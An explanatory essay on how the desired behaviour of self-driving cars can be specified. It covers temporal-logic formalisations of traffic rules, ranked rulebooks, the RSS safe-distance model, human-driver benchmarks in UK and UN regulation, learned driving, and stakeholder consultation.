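Linear temporal logic has no clock, so it cannot express that something must happen within three seconds. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. Signal temporal logic also covers measured quantities and gives each drive a robustness, a number for how clearly the drive satisfies a rule or how badly it violates the rule. If the limit is 50 km/h, a car at 47 km/h has a robustness of 3, and a car at 54 km/h has a robustness of −4. For an "always" rule, the robustness of a whole drive is the lowest value at any moment, so a car that drives at 47 km/h for an hour but briefly reaches 54 km/h gets −4. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, train a planning system on such numbers because a yes or no does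 not allow for reasonable deviations, such as briefly speeding to avoid an obstacle.

### From the traffic code to a formula

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) analysed the German rules for dual carriageways. They split each rule into a condition and a conclusion and added every exception to the condition in negated form. Then they broke both parts down into labels that software can compute from positions and speeds.

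One of these rules allows drivers to overtake only at a speed "substantially higher" than that of the vehicle they are overtaking. The formula is:

□((behind ∧ ○(behind U (left U in front))) → (faster U in front))

The condition describes a car that is behind another vehicle, stays behind until it is to the left, and stays to the left until it is in front. Any car that does this must be faster than the other vehicle, by a set margin, until it is in front. This translation contains at least five assumptions that are not in the regulation, even though it looks faithful.

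Esterle and colleagues had to define overtaking themselves because neither the German regulation nor the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic does. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lanes, passing and returning. Esterle and colleagues instead followed a 1968 court ruling that passing is enough, so a car that has been in the left lane all along also overtakes when it passes another. They used a speed difference of 10 km/h, which a court had set as the minimum for trucks, because they had no figure for cars. They also had to define which areas around a vehicle count as behind, left and in front.

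The operators add two more assumptions. "Until" requires the car to end up in front, so a car that draws level and stays there never meets the condition and cannot break the rule, however long it occupies the left lane. "Always" applies the test at every moment, including while the car is still following. A driver who follows a truck at the truck's speed, then pulls out and accelerates past, would break the rule as written, unless the area that counts as "behind" is very short. A lawyer who saw only a verbal paraphrase would probably miss both problems.

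Maierhofer and colleagues formalised the duty to keep a safe distance in a formula that Huang and colleagues restate. The regulation generally requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. Under the formula, a car must keep the safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle has just cut in. The car then has a time t_c to restore the gap. This exception is reasonable because a driver is hardly to blame for a gap that someone else has closed, but someone has to choose t_c. The safe distance depends on the driver's reaction time and on how hard each vehicle can brake. Esterle and colleagues point out that maximum braking has no clear definition and may change with the road surface.

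### What a formula makes possible

A computer can apply a formula to any number of drives. Esterle and colleagues turned each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that steps through a recording and flags violations. They ran these automata on public recordings of human drivers at a merge in Germany and another in China. About 1% of vehicles in the German recordings and more than 2% in the Chinese ones broke the rule that drivers merge in turn where a lane ends. In both countries, about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China.

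These figures depend on the study's assumptions as well as on the drivers' behaviour. Esterle and colleagues found many more safe-distance violations than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including a one-second reaction time. They also used the recordings to correct their labels, reasoning that a rule with a violation rate near 100% is probably mistranslated. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it means the formulas partly reflect how people drive, not only what the traffic code requires. They left verification by legal experts to future work.

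Researchers can also use formalised rules to prove that a car that follows them avoids certain outcomes, under stated assumptions about braking and reaction times. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), Rizaldi and colleagues formalised several traffic rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and verified some of them, including the safe-distance rule.

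Monitoring in the moving car is limited in practice because the planner computes trajectories only a few seconds ahead. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Every trajectory within the planning horizon is legal until the sign is close, and by then the car has no room to return to the right lane. Their planner learns to estimate violations beyond its horizon and can account for a sign up to 100 metres away.

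### Language models as translators

Manas and colleagues note that encoding a whole traffic code by hand is so laborious that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway driving. Several groups have therefore used language models to translate the rules. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn rules from the German regulation and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic.

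Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested how well GPT-4.1 could translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They used twenty rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. In their own method, the model first identifies who must do what under which conditions, then describes the road scene implicit in the rule, and only then writes the code. This method gave 15 correct translations, compared with 12 when the model translated directly from ordinary language and 11 when it translated from a simplified, controlled English. With so few rules, the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

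Some of the errors were simple logical mistakes, such as an "and" where the rule needed an "or". All three methods failed on three of the twenty rules. One of these rules forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is so narrow that the car would have to cross the line, and none of the translations captured the link between the narrow lane and the ban.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, worked on a larger scale and without formal logic. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to match each provision to features of the road and traffic. For a given scenario, the system retrieves the provisions that apply and lists what the vehicle must and must not do. They compared these lists with requirements they had derived by hand for 896 combinations of features. They scored the match from 0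 to 1 by shared words, which is only a rough guide to whether a requirement is legally correct. The system scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39.

Jian and colleagues then built a compliance monitor and installed it in 20 automated vehicles from research institutions at a national competition. The vehicles drove on real roads with simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. The monitor detected that 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings and that more than half failed to yield properly to those with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians at marked crossings. Experts confirmed these findings. Competition entries in such difficult scenarios are a poor guide to how commercial fleets behave, but the test shows that a monitor derived from legal text can work in a moving car.

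Both groups used models well behind the best now available, so current models would probably make fewer logical mistakes. But the law often contains no number to translate, and better models do not solve this problem, which is the first challenge Zin and colleagues consider.

### Terms that legislators left vague

Legislators leave some terms undefined to keep the law flexible. Zin and colleagues give "reasonable distance" and "due care" as examples. In their experiment, GPT-4.1 often translated such a phrase into a label like "safe distance" without defining what counts as safe. The label is faithful to the law, but a planner cannot use it. One of the twenty rules lets a driver cross the solid line only in exceptional cases. Translations of this rule by two of the three methods were marked "correct", although an engineer would still have to list the exceptional cases.

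Critics therefore object that translators either leave the vague term as it is or replace it with their own interpretation, which is easy to overlook. Huang and colleagues did the latter with the no-overtaking sign. The sign forbids overtaking, but their formula requires the car to be in the rightmost lane. A car in the left lane with nobody to its right would break the formula without overtaking anyone. Their paper explains that they chose the stricter version for "maximum compliance", but a developer who received only the formula would not know this.

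The usual reply is that every implementation has to fix a meaning anyway. Any car that overtakes has some smallest speed difference at which it will pull out, even if nobody has written it down. This seems right and is a good reason to prefer formulas to unwritten choices, but it shows only that somebody must choose a value. A formula applies the same value until someone edits it, even though a judge can find a 10 km/h difference sufficient on an empty road and too small in heavy rain.

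The reply also weakens the idea that the translated code is the public's own demand. German law allows vehicles to pass on the right in dense traffic. Esterle and colleagues found no official density figure for automated vehicles, so they defined traffic as dense if at least eight other road users are within 20 metres. The eighth road user therefore makes passing on the right legal. The legislature did not set that threshold, and the paper gives no reason for it, although it cites a court for the 10 km/h. Recording a source or a reason next to every threshold would answer most of the complaint about hidden assumptions. Salem and colleagues ask for much the same thing, so here translating the law differs fairly little from deriving behaviour from needs.

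### Ranking rules that collide

Even if traffic rules were translated perfectly into logic, a car could not always obey them all at once. Some conflicts are in the traffic code itself. Traffic on the main carriageway of a German motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulation does not make merging in turn an exception to right of way. Others arise from the driving situation, for example when a van blocks the lane and the car must either wait behind it or cross the line. If every available manoeuvre breaks some rule, a yes-or-no check rejects them all and gives the planner no basis for choosing.

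Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy developed rulebooks for this situation. An outcome covers the movements of the car and everyone around it. A rule is a function r that gives each outcome x a score r(x) of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation.

How developers define the score affects what the car does once it has broken a rule or cannot avoid breaking one. If the score for a 45 km/h speed limit were 1 for any drive that ever exceeds the limit and 0 for all others, slowing down after exceeding it would not improve the score. Censi and colleagues suggest instead counting the time the car spends above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it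 can. Developers can also base a score on a temporal-logic formula or learn it from data, so a rulebook can include the formalised traffic code.

A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a pre-order on it. In a pre-order, one rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or two rules may have no ranking relative to each other. If rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

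The ranking of rules determines a ranking of outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). That is, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie, as in alphabetical order. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the planner can always look for the least bad one.

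### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. A violation scores 1 and compliance scores 0.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: runs into the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
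| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Avoiding blockage ranks highest and a short path lowest. Suppose nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance. Then b is better than a, and c is better than d, which is better than a. However, b and c are not comparable, because each is worse than the other on a rule that nothing outweighs. The specification lets the engineers choose either one.

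If lane keeping has priority over clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. Trajectory a ranks last because it is blocked. Of the other three, only b stays in its lane, so it ranks first. Trajectories c and d tie on lane keeping and clearance, so c ranks above d because its path is shorter.

If clearance comes before lane keeping, the order becomes c, d, b, a. Now c and d rank ahead of b because they keep their distance from the obstacle.

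The authors also ran both rankings on their test car's planner, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The clearance score increased as the car got closer to the obstacle. When lane keeping ranked first, the planned path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle. When clearance ranked first, the path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room.

A strict ranking can be rigid, because no improvement on a lower rule makes up for even a small violation of a higher one. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car would pass a parked van with only a few centimetres to spare rather than touch the lane marking. It would cross the marking to gain the last centimetre of the required distance if the order were reversed. A human driver would probably compromise a little on both. Developers can allow this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores, but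 someone has to choose the weights.

### A collision the car cannot avoid

In another experiment, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles suddenly appear in the planner's input about 12 metres away, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 m/s². Its stopping distance was therefore 9.5² / (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres, so it could not stop in time. The collision score was the speed the car would still have at impact.

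A vehicle was driving toward the car in the car's lane, against the direction of traffic. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it hit another vehicle, because the longer path gave the car more distance to slow down. The authors then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by a third party. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle.

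Under the ranking by fault, the car collides at a higher speed to avoid being at fault. Some people would find that repugnant, while others would object more strongly to a car that swerves into a driver who has done nothing wrong. The rulebook makes this choice explicit as the order of two rules, but does not help decide which order is right. The ranking matters here only because of the braking limit. At 5 m/s², the car would have stopped after about 9 metres, short of both vehicles.

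### Who should set the ranking

In 2019, Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code for Level 4 driving in a limited area had about 15 rules. They estimated that developers would need about 200 rules, in roughly a dozen priority groups, to cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Their published experiments use only a few rules at a time, so they provide little evidence about how well people could oversee a ranking of 200.

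The authors put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion. They argue that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the rules and priorities for safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then settle the remaining details. A rulebook is a good format for such a public decision, but somebody still has to find out what the public wants. Without such regulations, engineers have to choose a ranking themselves, because the car needs one to drive.

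A fixed ranking can also serve as a test standard. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires every pair of rules to be either ranked or equal. Its controller first tries to satisfy all the rules. If that is impossible, it relaxes them in order of priority and keeps each violation as small as it can. The paper uses the same method to judge a drive afterwards. A trajectory fails if the controller can find another that does better under the ranking. This seems fairer than failing every car that breaks a rule, since sometimes no car could have complied. But the verdict depends on the quality of the ranking, and a car can also pass because the search missed a better alternative.

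### Whether one ranking fits every scenario

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) applies a single fixed ranking to 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings. Its planner sorts rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It computes a new plan ten times a second, which leaves too little time to optimise one tier after another, so it adds up penalties for all violations at once. Each penalty is the squared violation multiplied by its tier's weight, which is 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for regulation, 10² for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

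This produces a strong bias towards the higher tiers but not a strict ranking. For example, the planner is designed to keep the vehicle 3 metres from other road users. Coming about 2 millimetres closer receives roughly the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 1 km/h, so the planner will move the vehicle very slightly closer to avoid some speeding. A strict ranking would rule out this trade, though few people would object to it.

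The planner averaged 93.6% compliance on 16 safety and regulatory rules, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human driver and about 92% for two simpler planners. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same weight, the gap to the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to the highest value widened the gap slightly more, so the improvement came from the ordering of the tiers and not from heavier penalties.

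The averages hide some weaknesses. Compliance fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on the speed limit and on two rules about staying on the road surface, mostly in scenarios where the planner's path differed most from the human's. Twelve of the 25 rules evaluated had no dedicated term in the planner, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at pedestrian crossings. The planner did about as well as the human on these two, but the authors explain that some rules without a dedicated term seldom applied in the recordings. The planner also used the human's path as a weak guide. The experiment suggests that one ranking can produce roughly human levels of compliance on average, but it does not test whether people would want the same ranking in every scene.

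In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving rules, including avoiding collisions, keeping clear of pedestrians, making progress and driving smoothly. Because 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders, they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. Their baseline puts safety-critical rules first, followed by rules on keeping to the road, safety-enhancing rules such as clearance, rules that make the car predictable to others, and precautionary measures.

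To compare this ranking with human judgement, they used an existing dataset of 92 scenarios in which people had chosen between pairs of trajectories. The baseline ranking agreed with the majority preference in 80.9% of pairs. The best of three earlier models, a random forest trained on the data, reached 82.3%. A typical annotator matched the overall preference about 84% of the time, so the baseline ranking, which they designed without reference to the dataset, came close to the level of agreement between people. The dataset did not allow them to include progress or comfort, so the test covers only part of the ranking.

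The authors then searched for the best ranking for each scenario, always keeping the safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose to about 86%. They appear to have scored each ranking on the same human choices they used to select it, so part of the gain may be due to overfitting.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The baseline ranking places clearance above predictability, so it favours an evasive manoeuvre such as a lane change. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space and a sudden swerve would be harder to anticipate. The best ranking for this scenario puts predictability first.

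Developers could let the ranking vary with the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above keeping to its side of the road, and that a car with weak brakes should give more weight to distance. Developers could instead keep one ranking and define the rules more finely. Chang and colleagues note that a clearance rule that distinguished gaps closed by the car from gaps closed by someone else could have prevented the error with the pedestrians. Finer rules keep the priorities simple enough for the public to debate, but they make the rulebook longer and leave more of the judgement to definitions that few people will read. A single ranking seems workable as a default, provided developers look for scenarios like this one, where it gives the wrong answer.

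Those definitions also affect the result. The original rule on keeping to the correct side of the road applies to the whole body of the car. When Chang and colleagues applied it only to the car's centre point, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs of trajectories, and agreement with people fell from 81% to 79%. Classifying nearby vehicles by the direction the car was facing, instead of by its future path, changed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided between the two trajectories in 251 cases.

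## Using a safety benchmark or learned driving instead of a full specification

Censi and colleagues estimated that developers would need about 200 rules to cover the traffic law of Massachusetts or Singapore, and Salem and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a specification complete. Some researchers, regulators and developers therefore think that a full specification is the wrong goal. They can cite the licensing of human drivers, in which an examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, checks a fairly short list of skills, and then trusts the learner with countless situations that nobody has written down. On this view, an automated vehicle might need only a guarantee that it will not cause crashes, a good human driver to match, or enough examples of good driving to learn from. The analogy is imperfect because an examiner can assume that the learner already knows how children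 behave.

### A minimal safety model

The best-known guarantee of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observed that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot prevent another from driving into it. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a crash. The researchers interpreted the legal duty of care as a few common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, and expressed them mathematically. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is less about how to drive than about breaking safety down into conditions that a computer can check.

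For a car that follows another in the same lane, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum safe distance as:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated bounds, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can (b_max) while the rear car keeps accelerating at its maximum rate (a) until it responds, and then brakes at the lowest rate the model allows (b_min). The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which adds to the available room. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

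Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If the rear car responds within one second and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the distance is 13.9 + 1.0 + 31.6 − 12.1 = 34.4 metres. Other assumptions about the rear car give very different results:

| Response time | Minimum braking of the rear car | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 34.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 22.8 m |
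| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 13.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 9.0 m |

The longest distance puts the rear car two and a half seconds behind, and in busy traffic other drivers would keep cutting in. The shortest puts it about two thirds of a second behind, which many passengers would find alarming.

If the distance becomes too short, the car must make a "proper response", in this case braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies that this prevents a collision between cars travelling in the same direction. When two cars approach head-on in one lane, they share responsibility for avoiding a collision, and the model assumes that each accelerates for the full response time before braking. If there is a crash, the party that failed to make the proper response is to blame.

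RSS has advantages over a full specification. The car does not have to guess what other drivers intend, because the formula covers the worst they could do within the assumed bounds. The check needs little more than positions and speeds, so developers can apply it to the output of any planner, including a learned one. But the proof holds only while real conditions stay within those bounds. If the formula assumes that the rear car can brake at 4 m/s², and ice limits it to 3 m/s², the formula no longer guarantees safety.

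IEEE 2846-2022, the standard on assumptions in safety models of this sort, only partly settles the bounds. It specifies which assumptions a model must make about other road users in common scenarios, such as how hard they might brake or accelerate and how long they might take to respond. It leaves the values to regulators and manufacturers and does not require RSS. Leaving the values open is a limited weakness, because a regulator could publish a few such numbers after a debate the public could follow, which would be much harder with 200 ranked rules.

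Stakeholders as well as engineers should help choose the values. The 2017 paper requires a *useful* interpretation of the duty of care, because a car that drives too defensively would confuse other drivers and block traffic. How much delay people should accept for a larger safety margin depends on what they want from traffic. RSS also doesn't cover most ordinary courtesy. A car could keep every safe distance and still drive over a zebra crossing ahead of a waiting pedestrian, as long as it had no chance of hitting her.

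### A careful and competent human driver

A human benchmark covers courtesy as well as collisions, because one can ask what a good driver would have done in any situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses such a benchmark. It requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a Statement of Safety Principles and have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles.

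The "careful and competent" standard has the advantage of being familiar. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the existing legal benchmark for human driving. It is also higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

The statement is still a draft. The UK government opened a consultation on it on 17 June 2026 (UK government, *Automated vehicles*, 2026), with a deadline of 9 September (UK government, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that ministers plan to lay the final version before Parliament in 2027.

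In the draft, the government considers but rejects a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because small trials cannot supply enough data before the Secretary of State has to make a decision. If careful drivers caused one death per 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. Injuries are more common, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. The consultation cites research by the American company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, but Waymo could collect this data only because its cars were already on the road.

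The government therefore defines the standard through behaviour. Under the ten draft principles, vehicles should, among other things, follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and interact safely with vulnerable road users and the emergency services. When officials had to explain what a careful and competent driver does, they wrote a short and very abstract behaviour specification. It does not rank the principles, so a developer still has to decide when a car stuck behind a van may cross a solid line. It also omits explainability, which the government prefers to deal with elsewhere in the regulatory framework, so a developer could satisfy the principles without keeping the traceable record that Salem and colleagues want.

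The international standard is similar. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one version binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, while the other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. The binding version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

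According to the UK government, the pre-vote draft required automated driving systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The draft introduces this only "as a general concept". According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply the concept. They could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or assess a set of behaviours, with neither approach presumed to be better.

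Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator that a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. It also warned that, without independent review, a safety case could become a documentation exercise. This criticism seems justified, because a manufacturer that chooses its own reference driver partly sets the standard by which it is judged. Reference drivers already differ. According to the UK consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering one who is good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) describes a model called NIEON, which represents how a non-impaired driver with "eyes on" the conflict would respond to avoid a collision. This is a demanding standard, since few people are always alert, but it concerns only the response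 to a conflict, and much of good driving is avoiding conflicts.

Waymo's *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach called "Drivership", which judges driving by what road users expect of one another. The paper distinguishes empirical expectations, or beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, or beliefs about what others should do. On a road where most people speed, a pedestrian expects drivers to speed without believing that they should. The paper places good driving mainly among the normative expectations. It also adds "furtherance" expectations for behaviour that could improve traffic over time, such as an automated vehicle leaving more room for cyclists than people usually do.

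Developers can learn what people think drivers should do only by asking them or consulting laws and other norms, because recordings show only what drivers actually do. If Fraade-Blanar and colleagues are right, a human benchmark needs the same information as a specification derived from stakeholder needs.

Someone also has to decide how high to set the benchmark and whose safety to count. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants automated vehicles to exceed the safety level shown by recent accident data for the same service or area, because matching it would only continue the status quo. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians over some period, and an automated fleet doing the same driving would kill 20 occupants and 60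 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth even though pedestrian deaths would rise by half. The draft British principles exclude any "disproportionate" increase in risk to one group, which leaves open how large an increase would be proportionate.

### Driving learned from data

Some developers want the car to learn most of its behaviour from recorded driving. In an end-to-end system, a single trained model turns sensor data into a trajectory or into steering and braking, without handwritten rules. The best argument for this is that good driving is often easier to demonstrate than to describe. An experienced driver knows how far to edge forward at a junction with a blocked view, but could hardly write it down. A learned model also doesn't need an arbitrary threshold, such as the eight nearby road users that Esterle and colleagues used to define dense traffic, because it can adjust its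 response gradually to everything in view.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes learning the benchmark too. A "driver foundation model" trained on human driving would capture typical behaviour, and engineers could derive formal specifications from it. The model could also represent cautious or aggressive drivers in simulated tests of an automated vehicle.

But developers still define the desired behaviour when they select the data. Esterle and colleagues found that about a quarter of recorded lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind. A model that imitated those drivers would learn to do the same. Under the draft British principles, developers who use data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe should use data that comes from comparable places and represents drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who follow traffic rules. To select such drivers,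 someone has to decide what counts as following the rules, including the vague ones, which is the interpretive work that learning was supposed to avoid.

Developers can also train the model by trial and error in simulation. This requires a reward, a number that indicates how good each outcome is. If developers reward progress and penalise harsh braking, they have to choose how much harsh braking to accept for a given gain in progress, much as people writing a rulebook choose priorities or weights.

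Tests also describe the desired behaviour. *DriveJudge* (2026), a paper on evaluating driving with AI models that interpret images and text, includes a baseline in which such a model scores a drive directly, from 0 (completely unreasonable or unsafe) to 1 (completely reasonable). The model receives video frames that show the car's trajectory over the next four seconds, along with a prompt to judge whether the driving is reasonable. The prompt covers lane keeping, driving direction, staying within the drivable area, safety around others, progress and comfort.

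The list is a small behaviour specification in ordinary English. A car that waits for a pedestrian who is only reading a message does well on safety and badly on progress, so its score depends on how the model weighs the two. If developers used such scores to choose between versions of a driving system, that weighting would influence how the cars behave without any stakeholder having agreed to it.

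### The pedestrian between parked cars

Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers at Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, argue that behaviour still needs to be specified when driving is learned. They distinguish the uncertainty of the open world, which affects any automated vehicle, from the uncertainty specific to machine learning. A model can have up to trillions of parameters, too many for engineers to follow individually, and a slight change in its input can greatly change its output.

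The safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional process in which engineers check each level of a design against requirements written beforehand. Nolte and colleagues reply in the paper that the open world causes much of this problem, and that it also does so for handwritten software.

Their example is the hypothetical pedestrian, mentioned earlier, who is about to step out from between two parked cars. The street is a straight town road with one lane in each direction and parking along the sides. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time. The paper gives no speeds, but as an illustration, an automated vehicle that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 10 metres from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car stops in time from 30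 km/h, but from 50 km/h it hits her at about 41 km/h. To stop for someone who appears only 5 metres ahead, it would have to pass the parked cars at about 19 km/h.

The right speed therefore depends on how much delay people will accept to protect a pedestrian who is probably not there. Driving data cannot settle this, and a system trained to imitate drivers could learn not to slow down. Most drivers pass parked cars at normal speed without incident, so recordings would contain many examples of this and very few of a pedestrian stepping out. RSS needs an assumption about whether someone may be hidden behind the cars and how fast they could emerge. A careful and competent driver would presumably slow down, but a developer cannot tell from that standard by how much.

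Nolte and colleagues propose adding hidden areas to the specification and to the labels in the training data. They also extend an item from an industry list of driving competencies, responding to vulnerable road users, to include road users who are hidden from view. Developers can then use the specification to decide what data to collect before anyone gets hurt.

This is a good argument for specifying behaviour even when the car learns to drive, though it has limits. A requirement for labels suits a system with a separate component that recognises objects. An end-to-end model may not use such labels, so developers would have to turn the requirement into one about which scenes the recordings and tests must contain. A company with a large fleet might also discover the problem from near misses, without a specification. But it would have to wait for them to happen, and its engineers would still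 have to judge whether the car had been going too fast. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet fully connected behaviour specifications to the needs of AI development.

All three alternatives leave choices to stakeholders, or to whoever decides on their behalf. RSS probably needs the fewest choices, and these are the easiest to see because they are mostly bounds that a public body could set. With a human benchmark, legislators choose the general standard, but the manufacturer may end up choosing the reference driver. Learned driving seems to need the most choices, and developers can make them in data filters, rewards and test prompts that outsiders rarely see. The approaches can also be combined. For example, developers could put an RSS check on a learned planner, and regulators could compare the result with careful human drivers. Someone would still have to decide whether the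 car should slow down for a person looking at her phone near a zebra crossing.

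## Whose needs count and how they are gathered

Under the first of the nine requirements, developers must derive the specification from the needs of the relevant stakeholders, but the requirement does not define who is relevant or how to find out what they need. The people with an interest in what the car does include its passenger, a person looking at her phone near a zebra crossing, and a paramedic stuck behind the car. In their example, Salem and colleagues took the needs from German traffic law, so pedestrians, cyclists and ambulance drivers had no direct say.

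### Who has a stake

Passengers want to arrive on time and without harsh braking. Pedestrians and cyclists want cars to detect them and leave them room. Disabled road users want this too, but some of their needs are easy to overlook. The National Federation of the Blind UK wants automated vehicles to recognise people with white canes, and a British advisory committee on disabled people's transport has warned about streets where pedestrians depend on eye contact with drivers. Ambulance and fire crews need a clear road, and police officers need cars to obey their hand signals. Residents have to put up with blocked streets even if they never use the service. Operators want vehicles that make progress and rarely need rescuing, insurers want fewer claims, and regulators have to defend the vehicles they approve.

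Both disability bodies made these points to the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms. The commissions consulted on automated vehicles three times between 2018 and 2020. They received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings, according to IAAF's *Law Commission publishes report on autonomous vehicles*. The Law Commissions' *Analysis of Responses to the Preliminary Consultation Paper* (2019) covers the first consultation, which drew 178 responses.

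In that round, the commissions asked whether developers could ever program a vehicle to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move would face some chance of injury. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, answered that this would probably be necessary in most urban centres because of how people already behave there. Deafblind UK, a charity, would accept it only if the vehicle could stop before touching anyone who could not see it, hear it or get out of the way. Of the 125 respondents who discussed the question, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 saw a case for edging through, usually with restrictions.

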